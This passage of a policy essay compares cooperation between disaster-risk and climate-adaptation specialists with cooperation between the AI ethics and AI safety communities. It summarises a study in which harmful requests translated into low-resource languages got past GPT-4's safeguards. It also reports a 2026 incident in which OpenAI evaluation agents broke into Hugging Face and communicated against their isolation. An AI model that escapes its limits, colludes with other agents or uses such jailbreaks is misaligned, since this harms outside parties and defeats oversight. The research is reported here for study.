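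In June 2025 the department renamed the unit the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. A month later the White House's AI plan called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its framework. Work on fairness lost the most support, but officials also moved away from the term "safety". In both countries the work that survived was what officials could describe as national security, which covers only part of what catastrophic-risk researchers worry about.

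The European Commission's AI Office is closer to a merged ministry. When it opened in 2024, it had one unit for AI safety and another for regulation and compliance, with different specialists under a single director, like the departments in Vanuatu's climate ministry. Both mandates rest on the EU AI Act, so an official cannot cancel either by announcing it. The weaker one can still be delayed, as the proposal to postpone the rules on high-risk uses shows. The office must also promote the use of AI in Europe, which competes with both mandates for staff and attention.

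India chose a looser arrangement, announcing in January 2025 a safety institute made up of a network of universities and research bodies. The government had already funded projects on reducing bias, protecting privacy and auditing algorithms. This early focus on present harms suggests that the order of priorities in London and Washington reflects national politics more than anything inherent in such institutes. A network also makes it easy for each university to keep working only on its own subject.

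None of these governments has given its AI bodies a joint committee like Vanuatu's, with members from both sides and real proposals to decide on. Britain has a partial version in the joint forum where its regulators for competition, data protection, communications and finance have coordinated their work on digital services since 2021. If the AI Security Institute and the equality regulator joined, the institute could pass on signs of discrimination it found while testing for other dangers, and the regulators could tell it which complaints they receive. The main difficulty would be the institute's confidentiality agreements with developers, since it depends on their willingness to give it access.

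## Joint practical work and the bodies that carry it

Disaster and climate officials can build a cyclone warning system together without sharing a minister, a budget or a plan. Cooperating on a single task requires less of each side than merging, and it has produced some of the best evidence that working together protects people. Someone still has to arrange the cooperation, and some of the organisations that did this for disaster and climate work lasted much longer than others.

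### Measures that pay off either way

A no-regrets measure is an action worth taking whichever view of future risk proves right. Mitchell and colleagues called such options "a key area of convergence" between DRR and adaptation. Specialists who reason from past storms and those who reason from climate projections can support the same project without settling their disagreement.

Suppose a coastal town can afford either a warning system or a high sea wall, and its disaster and climate offices disagree about how much worse storms will become. The figures are invented and in millions of dollars.

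| | Cost | Damage avoided if storms stay the same | Damage avoided if storms get much worse | Net gain in each case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning system | 1 | 3 | 6 | 2 or 5 |
| High sea wall | 20 | 10 | 50 | −10 or 30 |

Both offices can support the warning system, because it comes out ahead in either future. The wall pays only if storms get much worse.

The name "no-regrets" is a little misleading, however. In decision theory, regret is the difference between what a choice yields and what the best available choice would have yielded. If storms get much worse, a town that bought the warning system gains 5 million dollars where the wall would have gained 30 million, a regret of 25 million, because a warning gets people out of their houses but doesn't keep the sea out. The town can limit its regret by installing the warning system now and reconsidering the wall when it knows more, as long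 as nobody treats the cheaper measure as a reason to drop the more expensive one.

Estimates of the benefits of warning systems are favourable but rough. According to the United Nations' *On Early Warnings for All* (2025), 24 hours' notice of a hazard can cut economic damage by 30 percent, and 800 million dollars spent on warning systems in developing countries would prevent losses of 3 to 16 billion dollars a year. Even the low estimate is nearly four times the amount spent.

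### From forecast to message to action

A warning system has four parts, and a failure in any of them can defeat the rest:

1. Officials find out who lives in the danger zone and who would need help to leave.
2. Scientists watch for the hazard and forecast it.
3. Officials turn the forecast into a message about what to do and send it by phone, radio, siren or messenger.
4. People act on it, which they are more likely to do if they have practised and have somewhere to go.

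If each of the system's four parts works for nine people in ten, independently of the others, the system protects about two people in three (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.66). Armero had hazard maps and a warning in 1985, but nobody ordered an evacuation.

Global Issues' *From Japan to Rwanda, early warnings are saving lives* (2026) describes how countries responded in July 2025, when an earthquake of magnitude 8.8 struck near Kamchatka, in the far east of Russia. Within 10 minutes the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center had sent out its first messages. Japan evacuated about 1.9 million people, and Ecuador moved more than 2,300 out of high-risk parts of the Galápagos hours before waves of about 1.3 metres arrived. Climate change doesn't cause tsunamis, but an evacuation route works equally well for a storm surge, so a coastal town gains from planning for both at once.

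Getting the warning to people is often the weakest part of an early warning system in poor areas. About 2.2 billion people were still offline at the end of 2025, according to EcoPortal's *Anticipar los desastres con alertas integrales reduce 6,1 veces las víctimas fatales* (2026), so phone alerts need to be combined with radio, sirens and trusted local networks. In Rwanda's Karongi district, a tea farmer learned from women's cooperatives, text messages, radio and loudspeakers that heavy rain would come within 48 hours. She reinforced her terraces, cleared her water channels and stored her dried leaves. Before a cyclone reached Madagascar in February 2026, Red Cross volunteers made about 600 door-to-door visits that reached 80,000 to 100,000 people, so each "visit" must have covered a whole neighbourhood.

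### Early Warnings for All

In March 2022 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, announced that the UN would work to protect every person on Earth with early warnings within five years. WMO (2023), the UN's weather agency, gives the deadline as the end of 2027. Four organisations each lead one part of the warning system, with UNDRR responsible for knowledge of risk, WMO for forecasting, the UN's telecommunications agency for sending messages, and the international Red Cross federation for preparedness. This division has probably held because each organisation does the work it already did. Hawkins and Fearnley cite the initiative as an example of successful cooperation among UN agencies.

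The UN asked for 3.1 billion dollars over five years, and about 2 billion had come in by November 2026. By then, 136 countries, or 70 percent, reported having a multi-hazard warning system, 17 more than in March 2025. The target is still out of reach at this pace, since the remaining 58 or so countries would need more than three years even at 17 a year. The count also includes any country that reports a system, whether or not its warnings reach everyone.

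The gap is widest where people are most at risk. In the 2025 figures, 52 percent of the least developed countries and 43 percent of small island states had warning coverage. EconoTimes' *UN Report Links More Comprehensive Warning Systems to Lower Disaster Mortality* (2026) reports that a year later island states still had the lowest coverage, while the systems in the least developed countries were the least complete. Many island states therefore still need to set up a system, while many of the least developed countries need to fill in the missing parts of theirs.

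The organisations doing the work seem to expect to miss the deadline in these places. CREWS (2026), an international initiative that pays for warning systems in the poorest countries and small island states, plans to have reliable warnings reach the people there at greatest risk by 2030, three years after the deadline. WMO, which leads the forecasting work, has cut staff as donor contributions fell, according to Health Policy Watch's *WMO Calls for Countries to Ramp Up Early Warning Systems*. The CREWS plan still strengthens one link between the two fields, because its steering committee asked for measures that match the indicators adopted under the climate treaty.

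#### What the death rates can show

Countries with substantial or comprehensive warning systems lose 0.55 people per 100,000 to disasters, counting the dead and missing. The rate in countries with limited or moderate systems is 3.38, or 6.1 times as high.

The difference of 283 does not measure how many lives a new system would save, because countries with good warning systems also tend to have stronger houses, better hospitals and more money. UNDRR's *Global Status of Multi-Hazard Early Warning Systems 2025* (2025) found more complete systems where national disaster strategies were more advanced, which suggests that capable governments take several protective measures at once. The reported ratio has also changed. UNDRR gave it as nearly six in 2025, while the United Nations was still using an older figure of eight that December.

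Single storms are also hard to interpret. The United Nations credits warnings and better disaster management with saving tens or even hundreds of thousands of lives when Cyclone Mocha hit Myanmar in 2023, killing 145 people by the UN's count. Cyclone Nargis killed far more people in 2008, but it struck a different stretch of coast, which makes the two storms hard to compare. The fall in cyclone deaths in Bangladesh over several decades is stronger evidence, because the comparison is within one country and spans many storms. Overall, the evidence that warnings save lives is good, though the exact effect is uncertain. No merged ministry or joint plan has equally strong evidence that it protects people.

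### Money released on a forecast

Relief money usually arrives after the damage. Under forecast-based finance, also called anticipatory action, donors and agencies agree in advance on a trigger, a plan and a source of money, so they don't have to meet or appeal for funds as a flood develops.

Pople, Hill and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Being Early?*, describe how this worked on the Jamuna River in Bangladesh in 2020. The trigger had two stages. On 4 July, forecasts gave a more than 50 percent chance that in about ten days the river would exceed its one-in-five-year flow for three days running. The UN's World Food Programme then began phoning families on existing lists of poor households to check their details. On 11 July, the river was forecast to reach 0.85 metres above the government's danger level within five days. This released money from a UN emergency fund, and the programme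 sent 23,434 households about 53 dollars each, roughly two weeks' food spending. On average the money arrived seven days before the flood peaked in the recipients' villages. In the 2019 flood, it had arrived 100 days after the peak.

Pople and colleagues compared these households with others on the same lists who got nothing because they had no working account with the one mobile payment company the programme used. When asked later, recipients were 62 percent less likely to recall going a full day without eating during the flood. Three months after the payment, their children were 5 percent more likely to have eaten three meals the day before. The comparison wasn't randomised, and families with a working account may have been better organised in other ways. It also compares cash with no cash, so it can't separate the effect of paying early from the effect of paying at all.

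Christian, Dunsch and colleagues have since tested the timing of payments in a randomised trial, reported in *Fast Action for Floods* (2025). They assigned 138 villages in Nepal and 300 in Bangladesh to receive money either within days of a flood or four to six weeks later. Households got the same sum in both groups, about 115 dollars in Nepal and 41 dollars in Bangladesh. The researchers interviewed families before the late group was paid and twice more afterwards.

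| Outcome | Early group compared with late group, before the late payment | After both had been paid |
|---|---|---|
| Food consumption score | 1.1 points higher (2.4 percent) | No difference |
| Share with acceptable food security | 4.2 percentage points higher | No difference |
| Use of coping tactics such as skipping meals | 6.8 percent lower | No difference |
| Symptoms of anxiety and depression | 0.10 standard deviations lower | No difference |
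| Satisfaction with life | 0.18 standard deviations higher | No difference |

The early group was better off for some weeks and no worse off later, so paying early brought a modest gain. There was no sign of wider benefits such as higher earnings. In Nepal, the money went out a few days after the peak, so half of the trial is about fast relief. Christian and colleagues point out that they couldn't study wrong forecasts, because they chose the recipients before the flood and a flood did come.

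False alarms are the obvious drawback of acting early. A fund that pays whenever the chance of a flood reaches 50 percent will sometimes pay when no flood follows. But the money goes to very poor families, who can use it anyway, so cash suits uncertain forecasts better than, say, an evacuation. A false alarm does more harm when it leads people to abandon their harvest or ignore the next siren.

Forecast-based finance also avoids the climate funds' additionality test, because it needs only a river forecast. The money comes mainly from relief budgets, so the approach releases existing funds earlier but adds little to them. In 2025, agencies acted on forecasts 146 times in 54 countries and reached 9.6 million people. They had 262 frameworks for doing so in 75 countries, 70 percent more than the year before.

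### What residents ask for

The Red Cross often begins its community programmes by asking residents to assess their own risks. People draw a map of the places that flood, list past disasters, mark the months when food or work runs short, and rank the problems they most want to solve. Their rankings mix cyclones with crop disease, bad roads and unemployment. Nobody has to decide whether a flood belongs to disaster management or climate change, a distinction that also meant little to the village committees in Vanuatu.

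In northern Vietnam, it made little difference to the work whether mangrove planting was called disaster risk reduction or climate adaptation. From 1994, coastal communities worked with the Red Cross to plant mangroves in front of their sea dykes as protection from typhoons. The planting later counted as adaptation too, because the trees also help against rising seas. They also gave villagers shellfish to gather and sell. According to *Breaking the Waves*, a 2011 study by the international Red Cross federation, planting and protecting about 9,000 hectares cost roughly 9 million dollars and avoided about 15 million dollars in damage to property and infrastructure, besides savings on dyke repairs. The federation was evaluating its own programme, but the mangroves are a no-regrets measure because they brought benefits under present conditions.

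Residents can also supply data. In an eastern suburb of Lima, Raquel Izarra climbs to her roof twice a day in the rainy season to measure the rain (Jessop, Aquino and Sharma, 2026, *Analysis-Disaster warning systems race to keep pace with galloping climate risks*).

Residents' experience cannot include a disaster that has never happened, so a good climate programme adds projections to local knowledge. It is unclear how often programmes do this. Keweloh (2015) interviewed Red Cross staff working in five Asian countries and noted, in *Integrating Disaster Risk Reduction and Climate Change Adaptation in Theory and Practice*, that few studies had checked whether national societies followed the federation's guidance.

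### Go-between bodies

A go-between body is an organisation, project or venue whose job is to connect the two communities. Three such bodies served disaster and climate specialists.

| Body | Who paid | What it did | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red Cross Red Crescent Climate Centre, The Hague, from 2002 | The Netherlands Red Cross, the Dutch government and later many project donors | Brought climate science into Red Cross programmes; helped to develop forecast-based finance | Still at work |
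| ProVention Consortium, 2000–2010 | The World Bank and several governments, including Britain and Norway | Brought banks, donors and researchers together; published methods for assessing community risk | Closed after ten years |
| PLACARD, 2015–2020 | A European Union research grant | Ran workshops and built an online search tool for both fields in Europe | Ended with its grant |

The Climate Centre has lasted mainly because it is part of the Red Cross network, which needs someone to explain what a seasonal forecast means for its volunteers, and will still need this when any one donor leaves. The centre also has practical work of its own. It helped evaluate a separate scheme, described in Kovalevski's *Effects of anticipatory humanitarian cash assistance to households* (2023), in which the Bangladesh Red Crescent gave cash to nearly 3,800 households before the 2020 flood. According to Anticipation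 Hub's *Does cash assistance make a difference before floods?*, the evaluation compared 222 recipients with 222 similar households. Maarten van Aalst, co-author of the 2008 review of the two fields, came from the centre.

ProVention had influential members and produced useful guidance, but it had no permanent income. After the World Bank passed its secretariat to the Red Cross federation in 2003, it depended on donors who could decide at any renewal that it had done its job. PLACARD was funded by a research grant with a fixed end date. Such a grant pays for meetings and websites, but once it ends nobody is employed to keep them going. The people who met at PLACARD's workshops may well have stayed in touch, but personal contacts are a weak basis for lasting cooperation, much like relying on a few well-connected authors to link the AI communities.

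The Climate Centre's record may make the model look better than it is, since a body that joins a strong parent organisation takes on the parent's priorities. The centre has done most on the hazards that Red Cross volunteers deal with, such as floods and heatwaves, and less on the slow changes that concern many adaptation planners.

### Agreement without shared reasons

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed a way for the two AI communities to cooperate without a go-between body or a shared theory. They borrowed the term "incompletely theorized agreement" from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who used it for cases in which people agree on a decision but disagree about the reasons for it. In one of his examples, three people can vote for the same law protecting endangered species even though one thinks that species have value in themselves, another wants stable ecosystems, and a third hopes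 for new medicines.

Stix and Maas argued that researchers who emphasise near-term concerns and those who emphasise long-term ones could likewise back some of the same AI policies for different reasons. They suggested protecting public discourse from manipulation by AI as one possible subject. Their own summary of the proposal reached readers in AI ethics through the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics Report Volume 4* (2021).

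A no-regrets measure is easy to confuse with an incompletely theorized agreement of the kind Stix and Maas proposed. A no-regrets measure has effects that make it worth taking under either side's forecast. An incompletely theorized agreement needs only enough people to support a measure, and they could all be wrong about its effects. The agreement also doesn't settle what to do once circumstances change. For example, people who protect a species for its medicines may lose interest when a laboratory learns to make the drug.

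### The campaigns over state AI laws

The fight over federal pre-emption, meaning a federal law that overrides state ones, is the largest test so far. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a proposed ten-year block on state AI laws.

The opposition was broad. Forty state attorneys general from both parties signed a letter against the provision, 260 state legislators signed another, and 17 Republican governors signed a third. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of AI companies and the present harms of their products, testified against it. Many civil rights, labour and children's groups opposed it in letters and meetings. Americans for Responsible Innovation and Encode, which had both campaigned for rules on the most advanced models, also opposed it, and Anthropic's chief executive argued against it in the *New York Times*.

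These people had little in common. Governors were defending their states' authority, and Tennessee's politicians were defending a law that protects musicians' voices from imitation. Civil rights groups wanted to keep rules on discrimination, and catastrophic-risk advocates wanted states to be able to regulate the leading developers while Congress did nothing.

Supporters of the moratorium then tried to split its opponents. In late June, Senator Ted Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed to shorten it to five years and exempt state laws on child safety and the use of people's likenesses, provided that the laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Children's advocates objected that companies would use this condition to attack the laws the exemption was meant to protect. Blackburn withdrew, the deal collapsed, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.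 That margin overstates the strength of the opposition, since even Cruz voted for removal once he had lost.

Republican leaders tried again in the autumn to pass pre-emption, by attaching it to the annual defence bill. Attorneys general and state legislators sent new letters, and in December lawmakers left it out. President Trump responded with his executive order on state AI laws.

The alliance achieved its immediate aim of preventing a law twice in 2025. But people with different reasons find it easier to block a proposal together than to write one. The two AI communities also cannot claim most of the credit, because governors and attorneys general from the senators' own party probably had more influence.

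The campaign became harder to hold together in 2026. Trump's order had directed officials to draft a federal law that would override many state laws but spare those on child safety, so groups that care mainly about children had less reason to fight it. Civil rights and catastrophic-risk advocates had no such assurance. The dispute also moved into the midterm elections. Leading the Future, a political committee whose backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had raised about 125 million dollars by the start of the year to support candidates who favour light national rules. In February, Anthropic gave 20 million dollars to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safeguards. Money on that scale made voters more likely to see the dispute as one between AI companies, which doesn't help groups that distrust both sides.

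The alliance therefore does well on practice but badly on durability, because it had no shared staff or budget and no positive programme to keep its members together once the threat had passed.

### Shared tasks in AI

Work that the two communities need every year would be a firmer basis. Three tasks are plausible candidates.

A register of AI failures is the nearest equivalent to a database of disaster losses. Present-harm researchers need one to show how often AI systems hurt people, and catastrophic-risk researchers need one to spot small failures that could grow. The AI Incident Database, which a group of non-profits and volunteers has kept since 2020, records wrongful arrests, self-driving car accidents and deepfake frauds. It relies mostly on news reports, so it misses failures that journalists don't cover. Official schemes can compel companies to report, but each has its own threshold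 for what must be reported. A scheme that records only very large losses would repeat the mistake of disaster agencies that ignored small floods.

Some audits and evaluations address both communities' questions. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach gave OpenAI's model 520 harmful requests in several languages. GPT-4 gave harmful help with fewer than 1 percent of the requests in English, but with 79 percent when the researchers could try Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani in turn. This was a security hole, because anyone could use a free translation program, and a fairness problem, because people who speak those languages had a less safe product. The model is long out of date, but the test design is still useful.

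**Protection of children.** Lawsuits over teenagers who died by suicide after long exchanges with chatbots made child protection a leading political issue in 2025. In September, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they assess the effects of companion chatbots on young users. In October, California passed a law that requires operators of such chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. The harm is already happening, so the subject belongs to AI ethics. But OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, and AI safety researchers study technical questions such as why training wears off in this way. Politicians of both parties also want to act. The risk for the alliance is that lawmakers may satisfy the public with rules for children and leave everyone else unprotected.

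### Five openings for joint research

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for shared tasks in a different way. They used a language model to record the points made about risks and safeguards in the 163 papers from either field that engage with the other or combine the two. They then grouped the results into 15 themes and identified five opportunities for joint research.

| Opportunity | What AI ethics brings | What AI safety brings |
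|---|---|---|
| Explain what evaluations can and cannot prove | Criticism of benchmarks that never define what they measure | Evidence that some methods for reading a model's internal state pick up the wrong thing |
| Map conflicts between safeguards | Evidence on who bears the cost of a safeguard | Technical work on resisting attacks |
| Govern openly released models | Questions about who controls AI and who can afford it | Research on misuse and staged release |
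| Study many AI systems acting together | Concern about shared components that all fail alike | Work on collusion and failures of coordination |
| Bring public oversight into the race between developers | Experience with accountability and legal liability | Proposals for audits and incident reports |

The evaluation problem seems like the best place to start. About three quarters of the 163 papers touch on it, with almost the same share in each field, and researchers in both make the same complaint. Working on it is also close to a no-regrets measure, because a test that measures the wrong thing is useless to people worried about either discrimination or catastrophe.

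Studying conflicts between safeguards is less comfortable but more likely to produce something new. Methods for reducing toxic language, for example, have made models treat text by or about marginalised groups less fairly. Mathematical work has also shown that training a model to both resist attacks and protect the privacy of its training data is harder than training it to do only one. Disaster specialists face the same problem when flood defences protect one district by sending the water to the next.

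Of the 38 safety papers that build bridges between the fields, 13 discuss the fifth opportunity, public oversight with real powers, compared with one of the 21 ethics papers that do so. Among ethics papers that reject the safety field's framing, 7 of 26 discuss it. Many of the ethics researchers interested in enforcement may therefore be the ones least inclined to cooperate. The numbers are small and a language model sorted the papers, so the pattern needs further checking before it can be treated as a finding.

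The least studied subject is the collective behavior of many AI systems, which only six of the papers discuss. Events over a few months in 2026 made it much harder to neglect.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which people share AI models. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that agents meant to work in isolation had been communicating with one another. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026).

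The incident concerns both communities. Agents escaped the limits their developer had set, which catastrophic-risk researchers warn about. They targeted another organisation's computer system, so an outside party also had a claim to redress, the usual concern of present-harm work. Yet the responses were separate. An evaluation group close to the safety field studied the agents' behaviour, and a state government went to court over responsibility. Researchers from the two fields do not appear to have held a joint inquiry.

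One reason is that nobody had the job of convening it. When an airliner crashes, an investigation board already exists, with engineers, specialists in human behaviour and a legal right to the evidence. METR depended on the access it was given, and a court will look mainly at what the law makes relevant. Both may give little attention to questions such as how a company should warn outsiders that its tests might reach their systems.

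### The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose president is the computer scientist Stuart Russell, is the clearest attempt at a body linking the two fields. It held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, just before a government summit on AI, and its second a year later at UNESCO's headquarters in the city. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh name it as one recent effort to build "hybrid communities". They also list joint doctoral programmes and shared standards for peer review, which others have yet to try at scale.

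Unlike PLACARD, a membership association doesn't depend on a single research grant to survive. It also gives authors a place to submit work that is too technical for an ethics conference and too political for a machine learning one. But a conference does little to change what people do, and separate sessions on bias and on loss of control would produce only the coexistence that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe.

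It is too early to measure the association's effect. The collection of papers ends in July 2025, five months after the first conference, so it can't show whether researchers who met there went on to work together. Signs of success would include joint papers by people from different fields and a budget that continues after the association's founders leave.

The history of the Climate Centre suggests that the association would last longer and matter more if other organisations needed something from it. It could, for example, keep a standing panel of people from both fields that reviews major AI incidents and publishes what it finds. Companies and regulators would have a reason to consult it between conferences, though the panel would be of little use without access to the developers' records.

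## When one community sets the terms for the other

Disaster and climate officials can run a warning system together without deciding which field it belongs to. If they merge, they have to decide, because a joint office needs one set of priorities. Some disaster researchers want adaptation to become a branch of their field. In AI, researchers who study present harms fear that safety institutions will take over their subject, while those who study catastrophic risk fear that a broader field will crowd theirs out.

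### Adaptation as a branch of disaster work

In 2015 the disaster researchers Ilan Kelman, JC Gaillard and Jessica Mercer proposed making climate adaptation one process within disaster risk reduction, and disaster risk reduction part of development policy. They reasoned that earthquakes, poverty, discrimination and poor construction also endanger people, and in many places matter more than climate change. Disaster and development specialists were working on other slow changes, such as soil erosion and wells turning salty, long before climate change became a political priority.

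One of their examples is a new school with natural ventilation for hotter summers, which is of little use if it collapses in the next moderate earthquake. Even a school that survives every hazard fails as a development project if only boys may attend. They also cite the 1970 earthquake that sent an avalanche of rock onto the Peruvian city of Yungay and killed thousands. The anthropologist Anthony Oliver-Smith called it a 400-year earthquake because he traced the city's vulnerability to the Spanish conquest, which had changed where and how people lived.

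Neglecting the other causes does practical harm. Delica-Willison and Gaillard (2015), in *Disaster and climate risks aren't separate*, point out that many governments plan for rising seas but ignore sinking land. Around northern Manila Bay, people have pumped out so much groundwater that the land has dropped by several centimetres a year, more than ten times as fast as the sea has risen. Delica-Willison and Gaillard also describe Filipino fishermen who go to sea with a cyclone approaching because their families need food that week. A better forecast does little for these fishermen, who already know the danger and can't afford to stay ashore.

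The main objection is that disaster agencies are badly suited to the job. The international Red Cross federation (IFRC, 2020) reported that many national systems still respond to a disaster, rebuild and wait for the next one. In IFRC's *Literature review on aligning climate change adaptation (CCA) and disaster risk reduction* (2019), Tommaso Natoli noted that disaster staff tend to learn from past events and that money and political attention peak just after a disaster. Past events are becoming a worse guide to future ones. More than half of the homes that Hurricane Harvey flooded in 2017 stood outside the area that planners expected a one-in-500-year flood to reach.

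The balance between causes also changes over time. A 2012 UK Government paper projected that growth in the number of people and buildings exposed to hazards would remain the main driver of global disaster risk in the short term, with climate change playing a larger part after about 2030. If that is right, the claim that climate is one driver among many will remain true but become less useful for deciding what to do.

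Kelman and his co-authors are persuasive about causes, but that doesn't settle which office should be in charge. They imagine a disaster field that tackles poverty and discrimination, whereas most disaster agencies spend much of their time on emergencies. Putting adaptation under such an agency could leave nobody planning for sea levels that rise a few millimetres a year. Kelman (2017), in *Linking disaster risk reduction, climate change, and the sustainable development goals*, conceded that "entrenched territory" made the proposal unlikely to happen.

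### Who is to blame for a famine

Disaster researchers also worry that governments can use climate change as an excuse. Delica-Willison and Gaillard write that after floods devastated Jakarta in February 2007, the Indonesian government quickly blamed climate change, which no single state controls.

Myanna Lahsen and Jesse Ribot make the wider argument in Advanced Science News' *How we frame the climate crisis matters* (2022). A storm that climate change has made stronger may do no extra damage in a well-protected town, yet double or triple the damage in a poor district on a flood plain. People who hear only about the storm will look to climate treaties and perhaps sea walls, and are less likely to ask why officials let families settle on the flood plain. In the journal version, *Politics of attributing extreme events and disasters to climate change* (2022), they observe that politicians may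 prefer to blame the climate, while the public may prefer to hold politicians to account for poor flood protection.

Emmanuel Raju, Emily Boyd and Friederike Otto made a similar case in *Stop Blaming the Climate for Disasters* (2022). Otto is a climate scientist who studies how much global warming affects particular weather events, so she was not dismissing climate change. She told Hood (2022), in *Don't just blame climate change for weather disasters*, that the usual talk of natural disasters "turns the attention away from the agency that we have as humans".

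The food crisis in southern Madagascar shows how hard it is to assign blame. In the rainy seasons of 2019–20 and 2020–21, the region got about 60 percent of its normal rain, crops failed, and more than 1.1 million people ran short of food. In June 2021 David Beasley, head of the World Food Programme, appealed for help and attributed the crisis to climate change, not war or conflict.

That December, *Climate change not the main driver of Madagascar food crisis, scientists find* (Tandon, 2021) reported on a study that disagreed. The study used rainfall records and climate models to compare the present climate with one without human-caused warming. It estimated that such a dry period should occur about once in 135 years in today's climate, and that warming had made it at most slightly more likely. It attributed the food crisis mainly to poverty, poor infrastructure and dependence on rain-fed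 farming, and found that pests and Covid-19 travel restrictions had made the crisis worse. Harrington, Wolski and colleagues, who included Raju, Otto and Maarten van Aalst of the Red Cross Red Crescent Climate Centre, later published the full study as *Limited role of climate change in extreme low rainfall*.

Rigden, Golden and colleagues (2024) reached a different answer with different data in *Climate change linked to drought in Southern Madagascar*. They noted that one of the main rainfall datasets drew on only three rain gauges in the region. They also thought annual totals missed what matters to farmers, who need wet soil when the rainy season begins. They used satellite images of vegetation to estimate soil moisture back to 1982 and found that the rains had been starting later, as climate models predict. They concluded that human influence had made the drought of 2017–2022 about 15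 times more likely, with a range of 8 to 27.

The two studies measured different things over different periods, so both could be largely right, and neither treats the weather as a sufficient explanation for hunger. If Rigden and colleagues are right, 14 out of 15 such droughts would not have happened without human influence on the climate. Even so, the region might have avoided a food crisis if its farmers had had irrigation, savings and good roads. When a disaster would not have happened without both causes, nobody can divide the blame into shares that add up to 100 percent, and people who name a "main driver" usually mean the cause they think someone should act on.

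Researchers who attribute weather to climate change have good replies to their critics. In Madagascar, an attribution study cast doubt on the climate explanation and drew attention to poverty. Leaving climate out of the explanation also has a political use, since it shields the countries and companies that produced most of the emissions from blame. And the effect of warming is sometimes very large. The record-breaking heatwave across India and Pakistan in 2022 would have been extremely rare without it, so a city that planned only from old records would have been badly unprepared.

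The best way to describe a disaster may depend on the country. Lahsen and other colleagues argued earlier that attributing disasters to climate change is more useful where many people doubt that the climate is changing, as in the United States, while in Brazil a government may do more for vulnerable people if nobody links the disaster to climate. This is sensible advice for campaigners, but it is awkward for scientists because they can't change a result to suit local politics.

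Attribution is a poor way to decide who gets help. World Weather Attribution, the network behind the first Madagascar study, notes that nobody has done an attribution study of Cyclone Nargis, which killed more than 138,000 people. Under a fund that pays only for climate-related losses, a hungry family in southern Madagascar would have had a weak claim in 2021 and a much stronger one in 2024 for the same hunger.

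### The case for sociotechnical safety

Politicians can blame an algorithm in much the same way. In 2020, after the pandemic led the government to cancel exams, England's exam regulator used a statistical model to set school-leaving grades. The model lowered about 39 percent of the grades that teachers had proposed. Prime Minister Boris Johnson blamed a "mutant algorithm", but ministers had asked for grades to stay in line with earlier years, and the model did roughly that. It relied partly on each school's past results, so a strong pupil could lose a university place because earlier pupils there had done badly. The government dropped the model's grades within days.

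The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson argued in *AI safety on whose terms?*, a 2023 editorial in *Science*, that technical work on models cannot by itself limit the dangers of AI. They called for a sociotechnical approach, which studies a system together with the people and institutions around it. They also wanted the public to help decide which risks count, what values AI should serve and whether companies should try to build extremely powerful systems.

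Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned this approach into a testing procedure the same year. They proposed evaluating a system at three levels:

1. Capability: what does the model produce when testers question it directly?
2. Human interaction: what happens when people use it for a real purpose?
3. Systemic impact: what changes in society once many people and organisations depend on it?

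A medical experiment shows how much the second level can add. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean et al., 2025) found that language models working alone identified relevant conditions in about 95 percent of test cases. Members of the public using the same models on the same cases identified them in fewer than 35 percent, no better than people who used whatever sources they liked. Users left out important details or missed good suggestions among poor ones. Newer models may ask better questions, but only a test with real users could show whether they do.

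Catastrophic-risk researchers can answer that public debate and good institutions work only if someone can see what a system is doing and correct it. A regulator can't govern a model that behaves well during tests and differently afterwards unless engineers can detect the difference. Public consultation would not have revealed that the OpenAI agents behind the Hugging Face break-in were communicating with one another. Climate specialists similarly complain that disaster agencies' experience of past floods doesn't prepare them for new kinds of floods.

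Lazar and Nelson did not propose abandoning technical research, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about who sets its priorities. Their position is strongest for systems that developers can already control, such as the exam model. It is weakest for a system that no institution could correct, although even then people could have decided not to build it.

### The charge of absorption

Some present-harm researchers suspect that safety institutions will adopt the vocabulary of AI ethics and little else. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe a version of this in which people use the other community's concerns as "rhetorical cover" without changing their own methods, priorities or commitments. They see this as a danger when the two fields share a venue but are never asked to discuss their differences.

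Changing the words can also weaken the complaint. Bristow and colleagues observe that "misalignment" is a euphemism when someone loses a job or a loan because of a biased program. The older word, "discrimination", describes a wrong that is usually illegal and has a victim who can sue, while "misalignment" describes an engineering fault that the developer can promise to fix in the next version.

Present-harm researchers also complain about who makes the decisions. According to Bristow and colleagues, they say that catastrophic-risk researchers come largely from elite universities and a narrow range of social backgrounds, and so overlook problems they are unlikely to suffer themselves. If such a group adds bias to its list of risks, it still decides how to measure bias and when the result is good enough. In *Safety Co-option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah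 Myers West made the related accusation that AI companies and safety organisations had replaced the established terms and methods of safety engineering with vaguer ones, which made it easier to justify using AI in the military.

In reply, safety researchers can point out that a technical institute has computers, engineers and early access to models that few ethics researchers could get. The institute's bias tests may protect people even if their designers have never read critical theory. Critics who object both when an institute ignores bias and when it studies bias leave it no acceptable option, unless they say what they would count as genuine inclusion.

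In the IPCC's report on extreme events, climate scientists adopted the disaster field's idea of vulnerability, but disaster specialists were among the report's authors and helped write the definition. An AI institute following this example would hire people who have studied discrimination, let them choose some of the methods and give them a say in what it publishes. The British institute dropped bias from its list of priorities, which supports the critics' suspicion that a topic is easy to remove when nobody with authority depends on it.

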